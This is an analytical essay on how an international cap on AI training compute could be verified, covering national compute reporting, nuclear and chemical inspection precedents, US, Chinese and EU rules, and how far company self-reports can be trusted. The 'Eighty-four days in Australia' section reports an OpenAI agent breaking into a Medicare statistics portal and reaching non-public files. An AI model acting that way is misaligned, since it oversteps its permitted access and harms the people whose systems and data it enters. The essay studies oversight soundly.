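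The chip owner's billing records would confirm the 76 million hours, so the government would have two matching reports. It would still not know the chips' utilization, which matters more.

| Who handles the number | What they know directly | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Parameters, tokens and utilization | Reports only the final run, or uses a convenient utilization figure |
| Chip owner | The customer, the chips and the hours | Knows the customer only as a subsidiary or reseller |
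| National authority | What the lab and the owner reported | Files late, counts a run twice, or leaves out military clusters |
| Inspectorate | The government's declaration and its own checks | Receives national totals that it can't match to any run |

The timing of reports matters as much as their accuracy. If companies reported completed runs every quarter, a run that lasted from January 1 to January 29 would first appear in an April report. If the government then spent a month asking questions, inspectors might not hear of the run until May.

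Reporting before training starts would avoid much of this delay. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a system in which a developer notifies its government, or an international body, before it trains a highly capable model. The company renting out the chips checks that notice before giving the developer access. At Abilene, OpenAI would file the notice and Oracle would refuse to start without it, so both companies would have to cooperate to carry out a secret run.

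The check is weaker at Google, which owns its chips and so would be confirming its own notice. A developer could also rent chips in a country outside the system, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges. The board suggests starting with self-reports or tamper-resistant records because more sophisticated hardware would take years to install, but it doesn't consider self-reporting a substitute for outside oversight.

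### National accounts, tested by inspectors

Nuclear inspections already work through governments. A country with a full inspection agreement must run a national system that accounts for its nuclear material. Each plant measures what it has and records what enters and leaves. The national authority collects these records and reports to the IAEA, whose inspectors check the accounts by counting items, weighing them and taking samples.

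Governments can report on what private firms hold, as they already do for nuclear material. American nuclear companies report their holdings and shipments to a national database, which the US government uses to prepare its reports to the IAEA. The European Commission keeps regional accounts for the European Union and sends its own inspectors to plants alongside the IAEA's.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looks for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools. One of these tools is the physical inventory listing, which itemizes all the nuclear material at a site by type, quantity, location and form, and notes any changes since the last list. The IAEA combines these lists with other records to check whether material is missing, much like the calculation for chips described earlier.

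For a data center, the equivalent would be a confidential inventory of chips, servers, networking hardware and cooling systems. Krawec rates its feasibility as low because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. That seems right for an international inventory, but a national government could demand one now, without a treaty. The United States started to do so in 2023.

Accounting for how chips are used is harder to copy, because a list of chips doesn't show which jobs they ran. A national AI authority would therefore need one ledger for chips and another for chip-hours. The chip-hour ledger would be far larger and would change every minute.

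Reports would also have to be more frequent than they are for nuclear programs. The IAEA reviews each country's nuclear program roughly once a year, and the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example could complete 12 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Under a separate voluntary scheme, countries can send the agency extra information as often as monthly. Monthly reports would be closer to the minimum for a training cap, and they would have to be compulsory.

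The IAEA always compares national declarations with its own inspection results and with public information, including news reports, scientific papers and trade data. Software collects the public material twice a day, and analysts confirm or discard each item. Krawec thinks independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's directory of data centers is already a partial version, and an inspectorate could use it to question a national declaration that left out a large, visible site.

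### Certifying the regulator

A less intrusive alternative is for the international body to inspect national regulators, which would oversee the companies. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed this for civilian AI in 2023. A new organization would certify countries whose oversight met an agreed standard. Members would refuse to export chips to uncertified countries or to import products that relied on those countries' AI.

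Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee aviation safety but does not certify airlines. Other countries impose the penalties. In 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided that Mexico's regulator fell short of the international standard, and stopped Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. It lifted the restriction two years later.

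Under a training cap, the international body would check that each country had a suitable law, enough engineers, and a regulator that used its right of entry. It could repeat a few of the regulators' audits to see whether it got the same results. American and Chinese labs would open their records only to their own governments, which would remove much of the dispute over trade secrets.

Even a good regulator can miss a serious violation. The FAA was among the most respected aviation regulators in the world when it let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Certification is better suited to safety rules, where better oversight reduces the number of accidents, than to a cap that a single hidden training run can break. It would also leave Washington and Beijing each relying on the other's regulator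 to vouch for the other's labs.

The nuclear model therefore seems better for the largest clusters, where international inspectors would test the figures themselves. Certification could still be useful in countries with only a few mid-sized data centers, where sending inspectors to every site would not be worth the cost.

### What Washington can find out

The US government briefly had the beginnings of a national record of large AI training runs and computing clusters. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, including planned ones, along with who owned the model's weights and how the company protected those weights. Anyone with a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, had to report its location and total computing power.

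In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies would have reported their past activity and their plans for the next six months, and would have had 30 days to answer follow-up questions. The department thought no more than 15 companies were above the thresholds. The proposal relied on the companies' answers and did not provide for inspections.

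The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The episode still shows that the federal government can design a compute declaration and start collecting answers within months. An inspectorate could have used the two thresholds with few changes, but it would have needed new legislation or a confidentiality agreement to use the data, because the companies had supplied it only to the US government.

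California's law on frontier models, SB 53, fills part of the gap. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. All covered developers must report certain serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

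SB 53 uses training compute to decide which developers it covers but requires them to disclose very little about that compute. When a developer publishes a framework under the law, readers can infer that its training compute has passed 10²⁶ operations, but not whether it reached 2 × 10²⁶ or 2 × 10²⁷. Companies that rent out clusters they own have no duty to report them.

Federal policy has moved toward voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. It has four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the result as industry self-regulation. Trump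 called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

The companies have since agreed to some dates. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that each will hire an auditor and set up its internal team by December 31. Minimum standards for technical controls should follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to hold a first board review by the same date. They have set no date for the auditors to finish.

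According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), these auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This differs from an inspectorate's job, because auditors could do it without adding up chip-hours. Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, whose billing records would be the best check on a lab's figures, are not among the pact's six signatories.

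The accord could still be a useful start, because an auditor with a contract, an office in the lab and access to its logs could later count the compute if the government asked. The bills before Congress could also make outside checks compulsory. For now, a federal official who wanted the compute total for a particular run would have to ask the lab for it or find a legal basis to demand it in that case.

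### What Beijing can find out

China's main AI rules apply to services rather than training runs. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Hundreds of services have done so. A company that trains a model without offering it to the Chinese public does not have to file, and the rules set no compute threshold.

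The same rules do require a provider to explain, during an inspection, the source, size and type of its training data and how its algorithm works. An official who knew the number of training tokens and parameters could estimate the training compute using the formula given earlier. No public evidence shows that Chinese regulators make this calculation.

China's government also collects information on hardware, and its industry ministry publishes national totals. In August 2025 the ministry put the country's AI computing capacity at 788 exaflops (7.88 × 10²⁰ operations per second), which equals about 800,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. To produce such a total, the ministry must have figures from provinces or operators, which is more than the US government has published about American clusters.

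Outsiders can't tell how accurate the total is. It may leave out smuggled chips and presumably leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Local governments that promised large computing centers also have a reason to overstate what they built.

Officials can ask companies about particular purchases. In the summer of 2025, Chinese regulators called in companies including Tencent and ByteDance to explain why they were buying Nvidia's H20 chips. The Chinese government could probably list the country's large clusters within weeks if its leaders wanted it to. Agreeing to give that list to foreigners might take much longer, as the dispute over audit papers suggests.

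### What Brussels can find out about American models

The European Union has the clearest rule on reporting training compute. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission when the compute used to train a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. They must do so within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that they will reach it, so the Commission can receive the notice before training ends.

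The Commission can also demand technical documentation that includes the training compute and the length of the run, and it can evaluate the model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. American labs that sell in Europe are therefore legally required to give the Commission a training compute figure that the US government doesn't collect.

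This is evidence that a compute declaration is practical. It also weakens the argument that American companies could never give such figures to a foreign body, since several have already accepted that duty in return for access to a large market.

The EU AI Act covers models that developers put on the European market. A lab that trained a model in Texas purely for its own research would probably not have to report it to the Commission, and a secret run that breached a treaty would most likely fall outside the Act for the same reason. The documentation the Act requires also describes models rather than data centers, so the Commission would not get a list of clusters to compare with the declared training runs.

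The Commission couldn't simply pass its files to a new inspectorate either. The Act requires it to protect trade secrets and lets it exchange confidential information with foreign regulators only under confidentiality arrangements. A treaty would need to extend those arrangements to the inspectorate.

| Authority | Main rule in December 2026 | Learns the compute of a run? | Learns where clusters are? |
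|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Voluntary accord | Only if it asks, case by case | No general duty to report |
| California | SB 53 | Only that a developer has passed 10²⁶ | No |
| China | Filing for public AI services | Could estimate it from answers about data and parameters | Has national totals; their detail is not public |
| European Union | AI Act | Yes, above 10²⁵, for models on its market | No |

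### Whether company reports can be trusted

No government has published a test of a company's compute figures, so nobody knows how accurate a declaration would be. Evidence on how companies report other sensitive facts is indirect, but it shows some of the problems that a national authority should expect.

Labs used to disclose more about training compute. In March 2023, OpenAI declined to give the figure for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Meta later released the figures for Llama 3 405B, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not usually do so for their leading models, so most totals for those models are outsiders' estimates.

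When a developer discloses enough about a training run, outsiders can check its figures against each other. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters on each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It also reported 2.66 million chip-hours for that training. For both figures to be true, the chips must have run at about 35% of their top 16-bit speed, which is plausible. This consistency supports DeepSeek's account of the run, but DeepSeek said its figures left out earlier research and experiments, which readers could not check.

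The best-documented test of a lab's self-reporting concerns research speed. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a risk report Anthropic issued in February. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

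In its next report, in August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR could read, was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

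METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". "Less than two" was arguably accurate, but it presented an uncertain number as below the threshold.

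A lab could do the same with a training cap by declaring only that a run was "below 10²⁶". Governments should therefore ask for the compute estimate, the figures used to calculate it and its margin of error, and let someone else judge compliance.

METR could compare the two versions because Anthropic gave it unusual access between August 12 and October 29. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it received, which included the training compute used in different parts of the research. METR was measuring the pace of research and did not audit the compute figures, but the list shows that a lab can give them to an outsider.

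Access also let METR see models that Anthropic had never released. The trend looked like a single jump when METR considered only released models, but more like lasting acceleration once it added the unreleased ones. If companies had to report models only when they launched a product, governments would not learn of such models, and could also fail to learn of a prohibited training run whose model was never released.

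METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers where a redaction mattered, but readers, who could not see the redacted evidence, had to take much of its judgment on trust. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena Anthropic and see the full report.

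The terms of such reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an earlier review of another part of the August report, was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions. The law would need to give a national authority better terms, since a regulator would be of little use to an inspectorate if a company could block its findings. The inspectorate would also need to know what the authority had removed from a report, and why.

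Several AI labs are willing to let outsiders assess them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment early in 2026, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). However, companies can withdraw from voluntary reviews, and a company has less reason to join the more it has to hide.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It reached both public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, 2026).

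Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) gives a timeline based on press reports and OpenAI's own account:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 18 | The agent enters the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI notices while reviewing its earlier training and testing |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare payments |
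| September 11 | Staff at the agency read the email |
| September 15 | The agency tells Australia's cybersecurity authority |
| September 22 | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

OpenAI took 84 days to tell the agency, and the agency took another 12 days to reply. The company said it had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account, but admitted it should have shared its early findings sooner. Emails and text messages that the government later released also show delays and worries among officials, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

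A report about a training cap would travel by a similar route, although this case involved a break-in rather than a compute total, and Australia was the victim, not OpenAI's host government. Some of the delay is easy to prevent. A treaty could name an office in each country where staff read reports around the clock, and require a short first notice within a day or two, with the details to follow.

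The first two months are harder to fix, because OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done. California's 15-day limit starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it doesn't speed up discovery. A firm would normally know about a large training run on its own machines, but a cloud company might not know that a customer had started one, and its government would know even less.

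## Whether other states have reason to believe the reports

A government could collect accurate figures from its companies and report them on time, yet still convince no other country. A report of compliance is credible only to the extent that the government would have been unlikely to issue it if one of its companies had broken the cap.

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose another country thinks there is a 20% chance that the host country has broken the cap. Suppose also that compliant countries always report compliance, while violators do so 90% of the time and otherwise confess, miss the deadline or file something obviously incomplete. Out of 100 such host countries, 80 compliant ones and 18 violators would report compliance. A report of compliance therefore lowers the estimated chance of a violation only from 20% to about 18% (18 in 98).

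Suppose inspectors also carry out an independent check that honest countries always pass and violators pass 20% of the time. Of the same 100 countries, 80 honest ones and 4 violators would pass. The chance that a country is a violator therefore falls from 20% to 4 in 84, or about 5%, if it passes the check.

All of these inputs are assumptions, including the perfect record of honest countries. Nobody has measured any of them for a training cap. The table shows how the result changes as two of them vary.

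| Evidence | Share of violators that would produce it | Chance of a violation, starting from 20% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report | 90% | 18% | 47% |
| Clean report that violators are more afraid to file | 50% | 11% | 33% |
| One independent check passed | 20% | 5% | 17% |
| Two independent checks passed | 4% | 1% | 4% |

A check that lowers a fairly trusting country's doubt to 5% lowers a suspicious rival's only to 17%, so the same inspection might satisfy Brazil but not China. The last row holds only if the two checks fail for unrelated reasons, which might not be true of two instruments that share one trusted cluster.

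Real checks would sometimes wrongly flag honest countries. If they flagged 10% of 80 honest countries, along with 16 violators, then accusing every flagged country would mean a third of the accusations were false. Inspectors would need further evidence before they accused any country.

### The case against taking a government's word

The argument against self-reporting is that the host government gains when its companies lead, controls most of the evidence, and would face only minor consequences if caught misreporting.

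A government whose labs lead the field gets tax revenue and military advantages, so it has a reason to overlook a prohibited run. But the run would hurt competing companies in the same country. If OpenAI secretly trained above the cap, Google and Anthropic would lose ground by complying. All three hire from the same pool of engineers, so Google and Anthropic might well hear about the run and report it. This rivalry gives much less protection if the government brings all the leading labs into one secret project.

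Governments rarely control all the evidence either. Sudan's government denies allegations that its army has used chemical weapons in the civil war that began in 2023. The Washington Post obtained videos, documents and text messages about an alleged secret stock of chlorine weapons, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026). Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have since asked Sudan for an explanation, and the OPCW has offered technical help with an investigation.

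The US State Department said that Sudan's national committee investigating the chemical weapons allegations was no substitute for an OPCW investigation, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Rejects U.S. Remarks On Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Sudan's government answered that it had never meant the committee to replace international procedures and was ready to cooperate with the OPCW, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int’l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations* (2026). Neither government claimed that an accused country's investigation of itself was enough. If the US Commerce Department cleared an American lab, other countries could likewise object that a US investigation was not enough.

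The premise that a violator faces few consequences is the hardest to rebut. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, after investigators had concluded that its air force used chemical weapons. The government responsible never admitted the attacks. Members restored the rights in July 2026, more than a year after that government fell, as Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026) reports.

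Sudan may also have lost some standing. It was not among the African countries approved in November for the OPCW's Executive Council, according to *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026). But Rwanda lost its seat in the same change, so Sudan's absence could be ordinary rotation.

Powerful countries have faced even milder consequences for breaking a treaty. Koplow (2013), in *Train Wreck*, pointed out that the United States and Russia would both miss the Chemical Weapons Convention's 2012 deadline for destroying their chemical weapons by years. The other members let them finish late, with extra reporting and visits, and only Iran voted against the arrangement. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

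An AI treaty could increase the penalty by making a violation automatically stop shipments of chips or chipmaking equipment. If fear of losing those shipments cut the share of violators willing to file a clean report from 90% to 50%, a clean report would lower another state's estimate of the chance of a violation from 20% to 11%. The report would still be weaker evidence than a single good inspection. Even after being penalized, the violator would still have the model it trained.

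### Did other countries copy the American exemptions?

The American chemical weapons law lets the President refuse an inspection and keeps samples out of foreign laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a 2003 briefing for Congress, these provisions were meant to protect national security and companies' confidential information. Critics replied that the treaty gave no right to refuse an inspection, and that other countries would adopt similar exemptions even if no president ever used the American one.

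The arms control researcher Amy Smithson made this prediction before the law passed, in "Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban," an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Some officials in the Clinton administration dismissed the refusal power as standard wording that would never matter. The chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions.

The prediction was right about samples. Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a review of the treaty's first two years, reports that by May 1998 two countries had told the head of the OPCW that they would keep their samples at home too. Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, written in or shortly before 2007, reports that India and other members had put a similar rule into their own laws. There is less evidence that the refusal power spread, since neither Smithson nor Tucker names a country that adopted one.

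Other American habits may have spread. Smithson recounts that when inspectors arrived with the wrong plug adapter, their American escorts would neither lend them one nor let them buy one. American officials also limited the number of munitions that inspectors could tag for sampling and tracking. Russia and South Korea later justified limits on tagging and sampling in almost the same words, and India objected to weighing equipment.

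Every host has its own reasons to restrict inspectors, so some restrictions would probably have happened anyway. But the American example made it harder for the United States to object. Some members, including China, Germany and France, threatened to stop inspections on their territory until it filed its overdue declaration of chemical plants.

An AI version of the sample rule would keep a lab's files at a trusted cluster in its own country, so other states would have to rely on tests done inside the country under suspicion. The chemical treaty dealt with disputed samples by sending them to at least two approved laboratories, and Tucker argues that matching results from different countries would make a finding much more credible.

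### Why nobody has demanded a challenge inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of violating the treaty can ask for clarification, call for a special conference if its doubts last more than 60 days, or demand a challenge inspection. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. An inspection is much harder to obtain under the nuclear test ban treaty, which requires a majority of its own executive council to vote in favor.

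Yet no country is known to have demanded one, even though the Arms Control Association reported that there had been both public and private accusations of cheating by 2004. Tucker notes that the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan, while Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

Tucker gives several reasons for the reluctance:

- The accuser might have to reveal secret intelligence to justify its request.
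- Inspectors might find nothing, especially if the accuser did not know the exact location.
- The accused country could retaliate by demanding an inspection of a sensitive site in the accuser's country.
- The Executive Council might reject the request as frivolous or abusive.
- The request would look confrontational, so governments often prefer to raise their doubts in private.

Tucker adds that the political hurdle rises the longer the procedure goes unused.

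In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syria over a suspected chemical attack without requesting a challenge inspection, the strongest tool in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW already had a separate fact-finding mission for Syria, which reduced the need for a challenge inspection, but the law journal article *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three governments should have demanded one instead of bombing.

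Syria also had Russia's protection. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 analysis by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari published by Uppsala University, observes that states do not use formal challenge inspections when a great power protects the violator. Under a training cap, the main suspects would be great powers themselves, so the problem would probably be worse.

The right to a challenge inspection might deter some cheating even if nobody uses it. But if other countries know that suspicion rarely leads to a request, they can infer almost nothing about who is complying from the absence of requests. Tucker suggests using the procedure first for minor questions, such as whether a plant should have been on a declaration, so that a request no longer looks like an accusation of cheating.

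Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and let unusual computing data trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another or expose a spy to get one. In the chip-counting example, inspectors could visit whenever the shortfall exceeded the margin of error.

If inspections were triggered automatically, the sensors described earlier might produce too many false alarms, and a government could avoid an inspection by withholding or altering the data. An alarm also might not be enough for an American judge to find probable cause to search an undeclared building. Automatic triggers would work best for declared clusters, where the law could make the follow-up visit compulsory.

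### What air samples revealed about CFC-11

A national report can be wrong even if the government that files it is honest. CFC-11, a gas once widely used to make insulating foam, damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, required countries to stop producing the gas by 2010, and their reports showed production close to zero.

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues found that CFC-11 was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or roughly a quarter, after 2012. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

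A year later, Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using the gas. The Chinese authorities stepped up enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level.

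Private factories seem to have been responsible, and Beijing may not have known how much they were making. A government that doesn't know about a violation will still report compliance, so its report isn't evidence that no violation occurred. Reports of compliance with a training cap would have the same weakness if a company hid a training run from its regulator.

The air measurements were convincing because China did not supply them. Anyone with the right instruments could sample the air outside China and repeat the analysis. AI training releases nothing comparable into the atmosphere. The nearest substitutes are satellite images and the records of foreign companies that supply chips and equipment. These show how much computing a country could do, but not what computing it actually did.

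Even the increase in CFC-11 emissions went undiscovered for about five years, and the monitoring stations covered too little of the world to locate all of it. An inspectorate would need its own source of data, as the scientists had, but it would need the data much faster because a prohibited training run could be over within weeks.

### Washington, Beijing and everyone else

The United States and China can test each other's declarations with spies, hackers and national technical means, which are ways of observing a country without entering it, such as satellites and intercepted signals. Harack and colleagues expect such methods to limit how much a government can leave out of its declaration, but they doubt that intelligence alone could give a country reliable, continuous knowledge of what a rival's data centers compute.

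Most governments have much less evidence. They can buy satellite pictures, but they can't check a Chinese lab's logs against intercepted messages. A few have better evidence because their companies supply the industry. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, and South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. These companies' shipping records could help an inspectorate estimate how many chips exist.

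The United States can compare a Chinese declaration with its own intelligence, but Brazil has only China's word and whatever the United States chooses to say about it.

If the United States does not accuse China of breaking the limits, Brazil might take that as evidence that China is complying. Suppose the United States and China would each discover and expose 60% of the other's violations. If Brazil initially saw a 20% chance that China was breaking the limits, the lack of an accusation would lower that estimate to about 9%.

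That reasoning fails if the two powers have an understanding to tolerate each other's breaches. If any violation had an even chance of occurring under such an understanding, the absence of accusations would lower Brazil's suspicion only to about 15%. If Brazil were sure of the understanding, its suspicion would stay at 20%. These figures also rest on assumptions, but they show why two rivals watching each other might not reassure other states.

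The United States and China could tolerate each other's violations without a secret pact. If American intelligence discovered a Chinese run slightly above the cap, the White House might allow an American one instead of complaining publicly. A public complaint could expose a source, or end a treaty that still held back every other country. The Cold War offers a partial precedent, because the United States and the Soviet Union discussed compliance with their 1972 arms treaties in a commission that met in private.

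The same period suggests that such restraint may not last. In the 1980s the Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of building an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. A new president could expose an arrangement that the last one had accepted, and engineers in either country could leak it. The two governments therefore seem unlikely to tolerate very large runs for long. Small breaches are a more realistic worry, because each government could decide they were not worth a crisis.

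### Mutual inspectors or an international staff

The United States and China could send inspectors to each other's data centers or let an international organization do the inspecting. The Uppsala data, from Andersson Sundén and colleagues, cover 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and used an institution's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

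Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a global AI treaty needs its own inspectorate. Mutual visits are manageable between two countries but hard to coordinate among hundreds, and a government would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political. The data only partly support this conclusion, because they record what negotiators chose, not whether other countries believed the results. More than half of the mechanisms in the larger treaties did without institutional inspectors. The 4.9% figure also represents fewer than five mechanisms, so the tenfold difference is only approximate.

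| | American and Chinese inspectors visit each other | An international staff visits both |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to find a violation | Strong, unless the two governments have agreed to look away | Depends on the staff's independence |
| What other countries learn | Whatever the two governments release | Whatever the treaty requires the organization to report |
| Main worry for the labs | A rival's officials see their secrets | Inspectors may pass secrets to their home governments or later employers |

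The best-known mutual inspections followed the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. This lasted 13 years. The arrangement was strong for the two governments, but other countries had no inspectors at either site.

Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of mutual inspectors. A training cap would need continuous monitoring, as explained earlier, which favors an organization with permanent staff and equipment. Two-country treaties do more to protect states' own monitoring. They contain all ten clauses in the data that forbid interference with national technical means and all seven that forbid concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend that a multilateral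 AI treaty also protect national monitoring, which would be new.

A team of inspectors from several countries might be the most convincing. An American engineer would have a strong motive to find a violation at a Chinese lab, and a Brazilian or Indian colleague could tell other countries if the US government ignored the team's findings. If the inspectors disagreed, the inspectorate could give both opinions to all member states.

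### Staff, money and data that would convince third states

Hiring inspectors would be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier labs may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is more than the OPCW's whole budget but about 2% of what Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia servers.

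Low pay would also make it easier for labs to hire inspectors away, and an inspector hoping for a job at OpenAI might hesitate to accuse it of a violation. The OPCW's seven-year limit on employment forces experienced staff to leave. An AI inspectorate could offer longer careers and bar inspectors from joining a company for some years after inspecting it.

Host governments can also put pressure on inspectors. Smithson reports that any member of the chemical treaty can bar an inspector from its territory without giving a reason. Members also agreed, at the urging of Germany, France and Japan, to let hosts photocopy inspectors' notebooks, which Smithson feared would stop inspectors from writing down their doubts. An AI treaty could limit how many inspectors a country may reject and let inspectors keep their notes private, though labs would want assurance that the notes contained no trade secrets.

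States can also weaken an inspectorate by not paying for it. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid. The OPCW warned that it might have to pause the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. In 1997, the United States and Japan withheld money, and the OPCW's director warned that inspections would soon have to stop.

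If the United States and China provided most of an AI inspectorate's funding, either could slow inspections by withholding money, without openly refusing one. Member states could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, or by funding the inspectorate through a small charge on every AI chip sold.

Rules on sharing data may matter most to countries that gather no intelligence of their own. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can see one another's declarations, but the OPCW, the treaty's inspection body, does not release what it learns from inspections without the permission of the countries concerned. A similar rule for AI would let the inspected country withhold the evidence that third countries most needed.

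The inspectorate could tell all members how many visits it had requested in each country, how many took place, what the host had refused, and what share of chip-hours it could account for, all without exposing a lab's methods. Members would learn far more from a report that inspectors had accounted for 99.5% of a country's chip-hours than from one that they had found no violation.

Harack and colleagues propose carrying out the most sensitive checks at a neutral data center in a third country, on machines that both sides have examined. They suggest building several centers in different countries, so that one could repeat a disputed test from another. The host country would take part directly in verification without seeing the labs' files. Laws against sending records abroad would be an obstacle, including China's restrictions on giving data to foreign authorities and any AI version of the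 American sample rule.

If neither power would change those laws, the files could stay in the lab's own country while third states held copies of the hashes, which would reveal any later change to the files. Engineers from those states could bring their own computers to the trusted cluster and repeat part of the training there. Brazil's government, for example, would never see the model, but it would get the result from its own engineers instead of from Washington or Beijing.
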